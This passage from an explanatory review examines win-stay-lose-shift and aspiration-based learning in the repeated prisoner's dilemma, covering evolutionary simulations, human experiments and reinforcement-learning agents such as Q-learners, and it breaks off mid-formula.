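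Against an unconditional defector, the learner's aspiration level falls to about 1. Mutual defection then stops counting as a loss, so the learner stops offering cooperation. Against an unconditional cooperator, the aspiration level rises toward 5 and the learner exploits its partner almost all the time. Adapting this way earns the learner good payoffs but treats generous partners poorly. It also means that an opponent may be able to lower the learner's aspiration level on purpose.

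Against tit-for-tat, the learner cooperates only about half the time, although constant cooperation would give it a payoff of 3. It cooperates most of the time with a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives a third of defections. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) uses reinforcement learning to explain how people cooperate in experiments.

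Tanabe and Masuda asked whether evolution would favor such learners. They first worked out which fixed aspiration levels are stable in very long games with rare errors. A population of WSLS players is stable, but so is one with aspiration levels between S and P if 3P is greater than R + 2S. In the running example, the two sides are equal. With Tanabe and Masuda's payoffs (T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), the condition holds, so a population with these low aspiration levels can remain stuck in defection.

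They then simulated 500 players, each of whom played 200 rounds with every other player. Each player inherited an initial aspiration level and a value of h, both with small mutations, and started every game by defecting. Over wide ranges of parameters, a defecting population evolved cooperation only if its players could adapt their aspirations. Players with low initial aspirations could reach WSLS-like behavior during a game, so the right aspiration level didn't have to evolve first. Biologists call this kind of help from learning the Baldwin effect.

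The learners needed mistakes, because without them two players with low initial aspirations settled into mutual defection and stayed there. Tanabe and Masuda also fixed β at 3 in all the simulations because that value supports cooperation. The simulations therefore show that evolution can find a suitable h and initial aspiration level, but not that it would find strong reactions.

### Satisficing algorithms for artificial agents

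An artificial agent may not know its payoffs in advance or see what other agents do, so a rule that needs neither kind of information is useful. In 2003, Jeff Stimpson and Michael Goodrich adapted the rule from the 1998 theorem into an algorithm for social dilemmas with any number of agents and actions. When all agents used it, they converged with high probability to an efficient outcome. Against selfish agents, it converged to the move that is best in a single round.

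Agents with adaptive aspirations can start with high standards and gradually relax them. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma start with aspiration levels above 4. No payoff satisfies them, so they keep trying different moves while their aspirations fall. If the fall is slow, their aspirations stay between 3 and 1 for a long time, and in that range mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both agents. They are therefore likely to find it before mutual defection becomes acceptable. If they started below 1, they could settle for mutual defection right away. A designer who can choose the initial aspiration level but doesn't know the payoffs therefore has good reason to set it too high rather than too low.

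Bennati, Dusparic and colleagues (2018), in *Volunteers in the Smart City*, tested a related algorithm in simulations based on real data. In one scenario, households decided whether to postpone charging an electric car. In the other, drivers decided whether to share their travel data with a traffic service. Contributing had a downside for the individual, but everybody lost if too few people contributed.

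An agent repeated its last action if the reward exceeded its aspiration level. Otherwise it had a small chance of picking an action at random, about 5% if the reward fell short by 1. Its aspiration level moved one ten-thousandth of the way toward each new reward, so if the reward changed and then stayed constant, the level would take nearly 7,000 rounds to close half the gap. These agents were far slower to change actions than Masuda and Nakamura's.

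Bennati and colleagues compared the aspiration-learning algorithm with a central optimizer and with Q-learning. The central optimizer was the most efficient because it had access to everyone's costs. The two local methods gave users more privacy and spread contributions more equally. Q-learning was fairer than aspiration learning because its agents took their current costs into account. However, the researchers had pretrained the Q-learning agents to prefer contributing, to reduce the chance that they would all learn not to. The study is evidence that an aspiration rule can run in a realistic application, though the game is quite different from the prisoner's dilemma because an agent whose contribution is decisive does better by contributing.

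Stubbornness may also affect how agents divide the gains. Napel (2002) studied two satisficing players in a simplified ultimatum game, in which one proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. He showed that they reach an efficient outcome in the limit, but his result does not specify the split. In his numerical experiments, players who adapted their aspirations slowly got better deals on average. If different companies designed the agents, each would have a reason to make its own agent more stubborn than its partner.

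### When dissatisfied players copy a neighbor

In another group of models, a dissatisfied player copies another player instead of switching to its other move. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012) placed players on a square grid, where each played with its four nearest neighbors. A player kept its strategy if its total payoff reached its aspiration level. Otherwise, it picked a neighbor at random and might adopt that neighbor's strategy, usually if the neighbor had a higher payoff.

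When aspirations were fixed, intermediate levels produced almost complete cooperation, sometimes even from a handful of initial cooperators. Low aspirations left many defectors satisfied with exploiting their neighbors. Very high aspirations left all players dissatisfied, so they constantly copied one another, which favored defection.

Adapting aspiration levels can undo this success. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) moved each player's aspiration level 1% of the way toward that player's payoff at every step. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 per neighbor, so a cooperator with four cooperating neighbors got 4. Defecting against a cooperator gave 1.2, and all other outcomes gave 0.

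Players started with an aspiration level of 1.6, and half of them started as cooperators. The number of cooperators first fell, then grew until about step 100 as they formed clusters. By then, a long run of high payoffs had raised aspiration levels inside the clusters to nearly 4, so a single defecting neighbor, which reduced a cooperator's payoff to 3, was enough to make that cooperator dissatisfied. Dissatisfied cooperators copied defectors, which made more cooperators dissatisfied, and defection took over almost the whole grid. Cooperation was certain to survive only if more than 99% of players started as cooperators.

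Surprisingly, a higher temptation to defect helped cooperation. At these settings, a defector with one cooperating neighbor got 1.2, less than its initial aspiration level, so it kept changing strategy and disrupting its neighbors. When the temptation was 1.6 or more, the same defector was satisfied and kept defecting, and more than 20% of players remained cooperators.

A shared loss brings both players in a pair back to cooperation, but a dissatisfied cooperator on the grid copies its next move from its neighbors. If their defection caused its dissatisfaction, it can copy that defection and spread it.

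## Do people follow such rules?

An early experiment suggested that most people follow win-stay, lose-shift. Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, classed 70% of their participants as Pavlovian and 30% as close to generous tit-for-tat. The participants were 58 first-year biology students in Bern who played for money and didn't know the theory of the game, according to a textbook account, Frozen Evolution's *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*. Each participant kept to one style whether the players moved simultaneously or took turns. As theory predicts, the Pavlovian players seemed to do better in the simultaneous game and the generous ones in the alternating game.

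The two groups differed mainly in what they did after defecting on a cooperator. About a third of the students nearly always went back to cooperating, and the rest nearly always kept defecting. But grim trigger players would also keep defecting, so the second group could be identified as WSLS players only if they cooperated after mutual defection. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, point out that the students rarely did this, and conclude that the data look more like some kind of grim strategy. Their point is hard to reconcile with the textbook account, in which both groups also followed their strategies in the other situations.

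One of Wedekind and Milinski's own findings favors the grim reading. Their Pavlovian players suffered less from defectors than theory predicted, which would happen if these players stopped trying to cooperate after mutual defection.

Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, went on to test the effect of memory load by having people play a memory game alongside the prisoner's dilemma. According to Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, this distraction moved players from WSLS to tit-for-tat. That would make sense, because a tit-for-tat player doesn't have to remember its own last move. However, Rossetti and Hilbe doubt that the methods would hold up today, since the players weren't anonymous and the whole lab saw their decisions. They also describe a 2014 experiment by Duffy and Smith with the same distracting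 task, in which players responded to the previous moves under either a heavy or a light load, but only those with a light load seemed to consider older ones.

### How researchers infer a strategy

A strategy specifies what a player would do after every possible history, but an experimenter sees only the histories that occurred. Experimenters can ask participants for their whole strategy in advance and play it on their behalf. They can also count how often each person cooperates after each of the four outcomes, but this works only if the person has experienced all four.

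The method behind most of the estimates below starts from a list of candidate strategies. Suppose a player follows one of them but makes the wrong choice with probability ε. If m of the player's choices match the strategy and n don't, the likelihood of those choices is

L = (1 − ε)^m × ε^n.

The researcher then looks for the mix of strategies in the population that makes everybody's choices most likely. If strategy s has share p(s), this means maximizing the sum, over all players i, of

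ln Σ p(s)L_i(s),

where the inner sum runs over the candidate strategies.

With ε = 0.1, fifty rounds of mutual cooperation have the same likelihood, 0.9^50, under WSLS, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate, so they don't help distinguish these rules. Three mutual defections are far more informative. If the player defects after each one, the likelihood of those three choices is 0.9³ = 0.729 under tit-for-tat or grim trigger and 0.1³ = 0.001 under WSLS.

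The answer also depends on which candidate strategies researchers include. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated from one treatment of an earlier experiment that 55% of participants used tit-for-tat. In 2015, Breitmoser estimated from the same data that 90% used a single randomizing strategy called semi-grim. A semi-grim player is most likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation, least likely after mutual defection, and in between when the moves differed. The two estimates differ on reciprocity, but neither suggests that many participants used WSLS.

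### Laboratory games with deliberate errors

Fudenberg and colleagues avoided the problem of unbroken cooperation by adding errors. In their main treatments, a computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the one the partner had chosen. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and then players moved on to a new partner. There were 384 participants across all treatments.

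Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. The researchers chose the highest benefit so that WSLS would be an equilibrium despite the errors. They fitted twenty candidate strategies to the last four games of each session. The table shows the estimated shares, with some strategies grouped together.

| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
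|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Grim trigger | 14% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| Always defect | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| Tit-for-tat that waits for two or three defections in a row | 6% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Grim trigger that waits for two or three bad rounds in a row | 12% | 46% | 26% | 16% |
| Others | 20% | 10% | 7% | 9% |

To check the estimates, the researchers repeatedly redrew their sample of participants at random, and the estimated share using WSLS was zero every time. They didn't detect a version that punishes for two rounds either. Tests on simulated players suggest that the method can miss strategies used by fewer than about 5% of people, so a few participants may have used WSLS. The fit is also loose, since the estimates imply that people departed from the strategy attributed to them in 9% to 12% of choices, on top of the errors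 the computer made for them.

In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people usually kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection, when a WSLS player would have switched to defecting. They did so 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in games without noise. Many explained afterwards that they had taken the first defection for an error.

Fudenberg and colleagues suspected beforehand that people would find it counterintuitive to cooperate after mutual defection. Rossetti and Hilbe add that a partner may struggle to read the intentions of somebody who does. They also question the evolutionary simulations, which often assume that new strategies are rare, so nearly everyone plays the same way. That uniformity suits WSLS, but real participants vary a lot. Even in the treatment designed to suit WSLS, 23% of players always defected, so repeatedly offering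 cooperation substantially lowers a player's payoff.

### Games without added errors

WSLS describes people's choices little better in experiments without added noise. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted six strategies to their participants' choices, and always defect and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the data. Without noise, though, a WSLS player in a cooperative pair would make the same choices as a tit-for-tat player, so the two could not be distinguished.

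In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Frechette asked people to design the strategies that would play in their place, which hardly changed how people behaved. People commonly chose tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but not WSLS. Romero and Rosokha (2017) likewise found that people used tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect in longer games. They also found that people reacted to more than the last round, in ways the usual estimates may overlook, and that these reactions caused cooperation to fall during a game.

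*Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) gives the best sign of WSLS in these later experiments. In its 100-round games, which used the payoffs of the running example, 92 people kept the same partner throughout and 96 got a new one every round. The researchers grouped people by the outcomes they met and how they responded, rather than starting from a list of strategies. They then fitted each group with a statistical model that allowed the group's behavior to change in stages.

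Among players with a fixed partner, about a third mostly experienced mutual cooperation and another third mostly mutual defection. One cooperative subgroup looked somewhat like WSLS players in the first 25 rounds. Its members sometimes retaliated, sometimes forgave, and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. They cooperated steadily for the next 75 rounds, so we can learn little about their rule from those rounds.

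More often, play resembling WSLS or tit-for-tat failed to produce cooperation, and Montero-Porras and colleagues think this was because people didn't apply the rules strictly. This is plausible for WSLS because players who only occasionally cooperate after mutual defection can take longer than the whole experiment to return to mutual cooperation.

### Moody conditional cooperation

In groups, many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when more of the others did so in the last round. In several experiments on networks, people responded this way only if they had cooperated themselves in the last round. If they had defected, they ignored what the others had done or even cooperated slightly less when the others had cooperated more. Researchers call this *moody* conditional cooperation because a player's response depends on the "mood" left by their own last move.

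Some people do not have such moods. In one of these experiments, 25% to 45% of players almost always defected or almost always cooperated (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*).

Ezaki and colleagues showed by simulation that moody behavior can arise in players who know nothing about their neighbors' choices. They placed 100 Bush-Mosteller learners on a grid, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each learner made a single choice for all four neighbors and compared its average payoff with a fixed aspiration level. The table shows the new intended chance of cooperating under their rule for a learner whose chance was 50% in the last round, using one of their settings for sensitivity to payoffs (β = 0.4).

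| Own last move | Cooperating neighbors | Aspiration level 0.5 | Aspiration level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | None | 40% | 17% |
| Cooperated | All four | 88% | 69% |
| Defected | None | 40% | 69% |
| Defected | All four | 3% | 8% |

With an aspiration level of 0.5, a learner that cooperated is satisfied if at least one neighbor also cooperated. A learner that defected is always satisfied, and its payoff rises with the number of neighbors that cooperated. In the full simulations, the decline after defection was mild or absent, partly because learners that have just defected tend to already have a low chance of cooperating.

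With an aspiration level of 2, in the WSLS range, a learner surrounded by defectors becomes much more likely to cooperate if it has just defected than if it has just cooperated, while people do the opposite. So the aspiration levels that reproduce human behavior are low enough to make mutual defection acceptable, as in grim trigger. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved such low standards as protection against unconditional defectors. Grim trigger with random errors but no learning didn't reproduce the human pattern.

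Several of the same researchers then tested the idea on people in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017). They had 200 students in Japan play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Half stayed in the same group throughout each game and half changed groups every round.

In fixed groups playing the prisoner's dilemma, the students cooperated more when the others had cooperated, whatever they had done themselves, so they weren't moody in the original sense. Their own last move only raised or lowered their baseline rate of cooperation. The learning models still fitted well in that condition, with a mean squared error of 0.16, against 0.18 for a moody rule and 0.22 for ordinary conditional cooperation. Predicting a 50% chance of cooperation every time would score 0.25,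 so none of the models predicted individual choices very precisely. In the public goods game with fixed groups, the moody rule fitted best.

The fitted aspiration level was surprisingly low. It was below 10 yen, the least that anyone could earn in a round of the prisoner's dilemma. The model therefore treated every result as a win, with higher payoffs reinforcing the last move more strongly, so it included win-stay but not lose-shift. The low aspiration level may partly reflect people who do the same thing in every round, like those in the grid experiment. A model that reinforces whatever a player has just done will fit these people well, even if payoffs don't affect them.

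### A fixed rule or a response to satisfaction?

Someone who uses WSLS as a fixed rule must cooperate after mutual defection, and most of the evidence indicates that people seldom do. This counts against the fixed rule, but not against the broader idea that people are more likely to repeat a move the more its payoff satisfies them. Depending on their aspiration level, which is the payoff they consider satisfactory, such people may behave like WSLS players, play grim trigger or keep repeating the same move. The broader idea is much harder to refute, however, because a researcher can fit the aspiration level after seeing the choices.

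This idea would be easier to test if we could identify the players' standard without inferring it from their choices. Zero is a natural candidate, since people dislike losing money. People tend to stay in mutual defection when it pays a positive amount and to try cooperating when it pays a negative amount, although in theory adding the same amount to every payoff shouldn't matter. In the games of Fudenberg and colleagues, mutual defection paid exactly 0, so players whose standard was to avoid losing points would have had no reason to leave it.

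People's responses to programmed partners also suggest that people do more than maximize their payoffs. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired 60 people with computer programs. Half met extortionate programs, which reward cooperation but keep the larger share of the gains, and half met generous ones. Both kinds gave people a similar incentive to cooperate, yet people cooperated 67.7% of the time with the generous programs and only 34.2% with the extortionate ones. Players could behave this way because they judge each payoff against a standard, and an extortionate partner more often leaves them with a payoff of 0 after they cooperate, or because they understand the incentive but give up some of their own payoff to punish an unfair partner.

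## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn such rules?

People seldom cooperate after mutual defection, but some reinforcement-learning agents learn to do so. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates how much each move will earn in the current round and later ones. Unlike a Bush-Mosteller learner, it has no aspiration level, so it can learn WSLS without anyone defining what counts as a win.

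### Q-learning with one round of memory

An agent that remembers one round can be in four states, one for each outcome of that round. It has two moves in each state, so it keeps a table of eight numbers. Each number, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted payoff from making move a in state s and then always choosing the move with the higher value.

After each round, the agent corrects one of the eight numbers:

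new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the payoff the agent just received, s′ is the state it is in now, and the maximum is the value of the better move in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

In the running example, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. After mutual defection, the agent and its partner both cooperate, and the agent gets 3. Suppose the agent's estimate for cooperating after mutual defection was 15, and its best move after mutual cooperation has a value of 28. This round gives a value of 3 + 0.9 × 28 = 28.2, so the estimate rises from 15 to 16.32.

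An agent that always chose the higher-rated move might never learn that the other move is better, so most Q-learning agents sometimes explore. An exploratory move looks the same to the partner as an execution error.

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy for a single agent in a fixed environment if the agent explores enough and its learning rate falls over time. The guarantee doesn't hold when two agents learn by interacting with each other, because each agent's environment changes whenever the other changes its strategy.

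### Where learning can stop

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked which of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies two learners could both settle on. A strategy is such a rest point if it prescribes the higher-value move in every state when both players use it. Otherwise a learner would move away from it.

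Always defect, grim trigger and WSLS are the only rules that pass this test over a range of discount factors. The table shows their values in the running example with δ = 0.9. Each cell lists the value of cooperating first and the value of defecting second.

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9, **10** | **30**, 13 | **30**, 29.2 |
| Moves differed | 9, **10** | 9, **10** | 25.2, **28** |
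| Both defected | 9, **10** | 9, **10** | **30**, 29.2 |

A player who defects on a WSLS partner after mutual cooperation gets 4, then 1, then 3 in every later round, for a total discounted payoff of 29.2, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Grim trigger and WSLS become rest points at discount factors of 1/3 and 1/2, the same as their equilibrium thresholds without exploration.

Tit-for-tat fails because the best response to it is unconditional cooperation. With δ = 0.9, for example, a player who has just defected on a tit-for-tat partner values cooperating at 27 and defecting at 25.3.

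Usui and Ueda also ran Q-learning against fixed partners, with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0. Against a WSLS partner, the learner adopted WSLS at a discount factor of 0.9 and always defected at 0.2, as the theory predicts. Against a grim trigger partner at 0.2, it learned grim trigger, although always defecting would have yielded a higher payoff. The first defection ended cooperation permanently, so the learner had only one chance to learn the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. When the partner made mistakes in 1% of its moves, cooperation sometimes resumed, and the learner correctly learned to always defect.

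### How often do two learners reach WSLS?

In the running example with δ = 0.9, all three rest points exist. Two of them lead to defection once players make mistakes, so the outcome depends on which one the learners reach.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied this with two agents that each kept their own table. They used a close relative of Q-learning called Expected SARSA, which allows for the agent's own exploration when it estimates the value of the next state. They set R to 1 and P to 0, and each agent moved at random with probability ε. Half of those random moves happen to be the higher-rated one, so ε = 0.01 means that an agent takes the lower-rated move in 0.5% of rounds. WSLS is then a rest point if

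δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²].

With T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, their conditions give these ranges:

| Share of random moves (ε) | Discount factor for WSLS | Discount factor for grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Above 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.99 |
| 10% | Above 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.90 |
| 30% | Above 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.89 |

Exploration makes WSLS harder to sustain, but it also rules out grim trigger for very patient agents. If a grim trigger partner cooperates at random during mutual defection, an agent that cooperates in the same round gets a long spell of cooperation. A patient agent therefore does better to keep cooperating until this happens. Always defecting is a rest point at any discount factor.

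Barfuss and Meylahn then estimated how often learners reach WSLS, using a discount factor of 0.99 in their simulations. If each agent jumps straight to the best response to its partner's last strategy, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies lead to WSLS. If agents instead learn in small steps from average payoffs, which removes the effect of chance, they reach WSLS from at most 40–50% of random starting values, and only when the learning rate and the share of random moves are both below about 0.1. Above that, more than half of the starting values lead to always defecting.

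Adding randomness to the learning process raised the success rate to over 80%. In these runs, agents learned from the payoffs they actually received and updated their values after every batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. The share of pairs using WSLS kept rising, while the shares using the other two strategies rose at first and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations can push learners out of any strategy, but push them out of WSLS less often.

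Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, turned this idea into a prediction. A strategy is fragile if two moves have nearly the same value in some state, because a little bad luck can then reverse their order. They therefore compared the smallest gap under WSLS with the smallest gap under always defect. Without exploration, WSLS has the larger one if

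δ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 1, so always defect is sturdier than WSLS at any discount factor. In the table above, where δ = 0.9, the smallest gap is 0.8 for WSLS and 1 for always defect. In games where a cooperator gives up c and the partner gains b, WSLS can be sturdier only if b is more than 3c, and in the running example b is exactly 3c.

With Barfuss and Meylahn's payoffs and 10% random moves, Meylahn and Schäfer's full formula gives a discount-factor threshold of 0.90, above which WSLS should win. The agents in the batch simulations had a discount factor of 0.99, so the 80% figure may be a poor guide to games with a stronger temptation to defect or less patient agents.

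Meylahn and Schäfer tested their formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, in runs of 200 million rounds. The agents never stopped learning or exploring, so they kept switching strategies. Predictions were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting the same for mutual cooperation. Near the threshold, agents often exploited each other, so escaping mutual defection did not always mean steady cooperation.

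With the widely used payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, WSLS isn't a rest point. In *Kant-Q* (2026), two independent Q-learners with these payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and heavy exploration learned to always defect.

### How long learning takes

Barfuss and Meylahn's batch learners needed around 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and agents that updated after every round needed around a million. At one round a minute, the batch learners would take 69 days and the other agents almost two years. The aspiration learners that Masuda and Nakamura simulated needed only about a hundred rounds.

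In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had Q-learning agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found little cooperation between two learners. Barfuss and Meylahn's results suggest that the trials may have been too short, and included too little exploration, for cooperation to develop.

But too much exploration can hinder cooperation. In Barfuss and Meylahn's robustness checks, agents that moved at random 30% of the time cooperated little, while those that did so only 3% of the time learned more slowly than agents with intermediate rates. With some settings, nearly all pairs reached WSLS within two million rounds.

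### A proof that self-play can lead to WSLS

The results above come from simulations, apart from the stability conditions. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) that two Q-learning players can move from always defecting to WSLS. The players learn through *self-play*, meaning that both choose their moves from the same table of values. The proof requires δ to be above (T − R)/(R − P), the usual threshold for WSLS, and its simplest version has no exploration.

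The proof follows the players through three phases. To see how it works, take the running example with δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and these starting values:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 25 | 28 |
| Both defected | 15 | 16 |

If the moves differed, defecting also has the higher value. The players therefore start as unconditional defectors, and the first round follows mutual defection.

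| Rounds | Moves | Effect on the values |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Both defect | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 16 to 14.96, below cooperating |
| 20–25 | Both cooperate, then both defect, three times over | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 28 to 24.93, below cooperating |
| 26 onward | Both cooperate | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 25 toward 30 |

In the first phase, the players get 1 every round, which is worth 10 in the long run. Their estimate of the value of defecting drops toward 10 until cooperating looks better.

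They then cooperate only after mutual defection, a strategy that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. An aspiration level between 3 and 4 produces the same rule. The players' payoffs alternate between 3 and 1, and each time they defect after mutual cooperation, they lower their estimate of the value of doing so. Eventually they cooperate after mutual cooperation too, which makes their strategy WSLS. They have no reason to leave it, because steady cooperation is worth 30.

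The time this takes is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles it.

The starting values have to be optimistic, but not too optimistic. In this example, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 10 and about 19.5, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between about 19.5 and 30. In general, the three limits are

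P/(1 − δ), (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) and R/(1 − δ).

They are the values of endless mutual defection, of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and of endless mutual cooperation. If the first estimate starts below 10, as it would if all the estimates started near zero, defecting never looks worse than cooperating, and the players never try cooperating. If the second starts below 19.5, the players can alternate forever.

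The retaliation in this version of WSLS isn't learned. Two players with the same table and no exploration always make the same move, so their moves never differ. They would defect after a round with different moves only because their initial values favored defection in every state. The proof shows how unconditional defectors can learn to offer cooperation and sustain it, but not how they could learn to punish a defector.

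### Adding exploration and neural networks

Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to players that explore. If the learning rate and exploration rate are small enough, the players very probably switch from always defecting to either WSLS or lose-shift. This result is weaker because the players may end up at lose-shift, and two lose-shift players average only 2 a round in the running example. Bertrand and colleagues count both strategies as cooperative.

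They also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, all with optimistic starting values. Cooperation was common when both rates were low. It never occurred when players took the lower-rated move 20% of the time (ε = 0.4 in Barfuss and Meylahn's definition).

Bertrand and colleagues' explanation is that WSLS stops being a rest point with this much exploration, but their own formula doesn't support this. With their payoffs and discount factor, the advantage of cooperating after matching moves falls from 0.76 without exploration to 0.12 at a 20% exploration rate, and disappears only at about 26%. A more likely explanation is that an advantage of 0.12 is too small to survive the random fluctuations of learning, which is how Meylahn and Schäfer explain why learners leave a strategy.

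In more complex agents, a neural network replaces the table, so a designer can't simply type in the starting values. Bertrand and colleagues instead first trained a small network for 500 iterations against a partner that moved at random. The best strategy against such a partner is always to defect, but the payoffs are good because the partner cooperates half the time. In the running example with δ = 0.9, an agent trained this way would come to value defecting at 25 and cooperating at 24 in every state. It would therefore start by defecting, with both values far above the 10 that mutual defection is worth.

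The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. It learned to cooperate after being exploited, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. Around iteration 6,000 it started defecting after being exploited, which completed WSLS. The players in the proof without exploration did not learn to retaliate in this way.

### What the proof leaves out

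The biggest restriction is self-play, which is a reasonable model of two copies of one agent that keep learning from shared experience, but not of agents that different companies have trained separately. Because self-play agents share a table, they try cooperation in the same round and both find it rewarding. A learner with its own table may try cooperation while its partner is still defecting, receive a payoff of 0 and learn that cooperation is unrewarding. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents had separate tables and still mostly reached WSLS, but that evidence comes from simulations with favorable payoffs.

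Starting values may matter less if agents explore a lot at the beginning. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) tested this in a game where cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does. Agents that began by moving entirely at random almost always learned to cooperate unconditionally. With an initial exploration setting of only 0.02, the strategy they learned depended on their starting values. The prisoner's dilemma has several quite different rest points, so starting values could matter at least as much there.

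Limiting memory to one round also leaves few strategies that can compete with WSLS. With two or three rounds of memory, a Q-learner could learn strategies that punish for longer or resist unconditional defectors, and WSLS did worse against such strategies in Murase and Baek's evolutionary simulations. The proofs and simulations above don't show which of these strategies a Q-learner would learn.

### Learners without memory

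A Q-learner with no memory of the last round has only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting, so it can't retaliate. Always defecting is the only ordinary rest point, but such learners can still cooperate for long periods.

Suppose both players rate cooperation higher than defection. Now and then one tries defecting and gets 4, so its value for defection rises. Once both players rate defection higher, they defect together, get 1 each and soon rate it lower again. Each player's values for the two actions end up nearly tied, and the players switch back and forth.

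Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, calculated when this can happen if two players start with equally optimistic values. In a game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, the share of random moves has to be below

1 − √(c/b),

or about 42% in the running example. When exploration is rare, the players cooperate nearly all the time. But this cooperation rests on an error. Each player sees low payoffs when it defects because its partner happens to defect in the same rounds, not because its partner is responding to it. With more exploration, the players would discover that defecting pays more whatever the other does. Bertrand and colleagues likewise describe this partial cooperation as an artifact of having no memory.

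The pattern looks a little like WSLS, since both players return to cooperation after a run of poor payoffs. An observer could distinguish the two by making one player defect once. A WSLS partner would defect in the next round, while a partner without memory would usually keep cooperating.

### Learners that adjust their probabilities directly

Policy-gradient learners don't compare the values of two moves. They change their probabilities of cooperating in whichever direction raises their expected payoff fastest.

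Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 such learners, each playing against everyone in the population. Each player had a reactive strategy, cooperating with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. A player who cooperates slightly more often loses c for each extra act of cooperation and gets back b(p − q), where p and q are the partner's probabilities. So a player gains by becoming more cooperative only if the partner's p − q is greater than c/b.

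With random starting strategies and b twice as large as c, players ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but when some learned much faster than others, the population reached generous tit-for-tat and cooperated at close to the best possible level.

In both cases, the players first stopped forgiving defections. Slow learners were still returning cooperation at that point, and when there were enough of them, the others did better by returning cooperation too.

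These players could not have learned WSLS because it isn't a reactive strategy, but their learning method doesn't rule it out. Geng and colleagues showed that for actor-critic learners, which adjust their probabilities using estimated values, WSLS is stable under the same condition as for Q-learners, provided that they remember both players' moves. Stability doesn't guarantee that learners will reach WSLS, however. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's review of earlier work, two gradient learners that play only each other typically fall short of full cooperation.

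### When the environment reacts

In all these games, the payoffs stay the same from round to round. Geng and colleagues also studied games in which the players' behavior changes the payoff for cooperating.

In the two-player version, a player who cooperates always loses 1, and the partner gains 5 if the environment is in good condition or 2 if it is degraded. If both players cooperate, the environment is in good condition in the next round, and if either defects, it is degraded. The players see the condition of the environment but not each other's moves.

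A player who defects in the good environment saves 1 now. If everybody otherwise cooperates, the environment is degraded for one round, in which the player receives 2 from its partner instead of 5. Cooperating in both conditions is therefore stable if δ is above 1/3, or in general

δ > c/(b_A − b_B),

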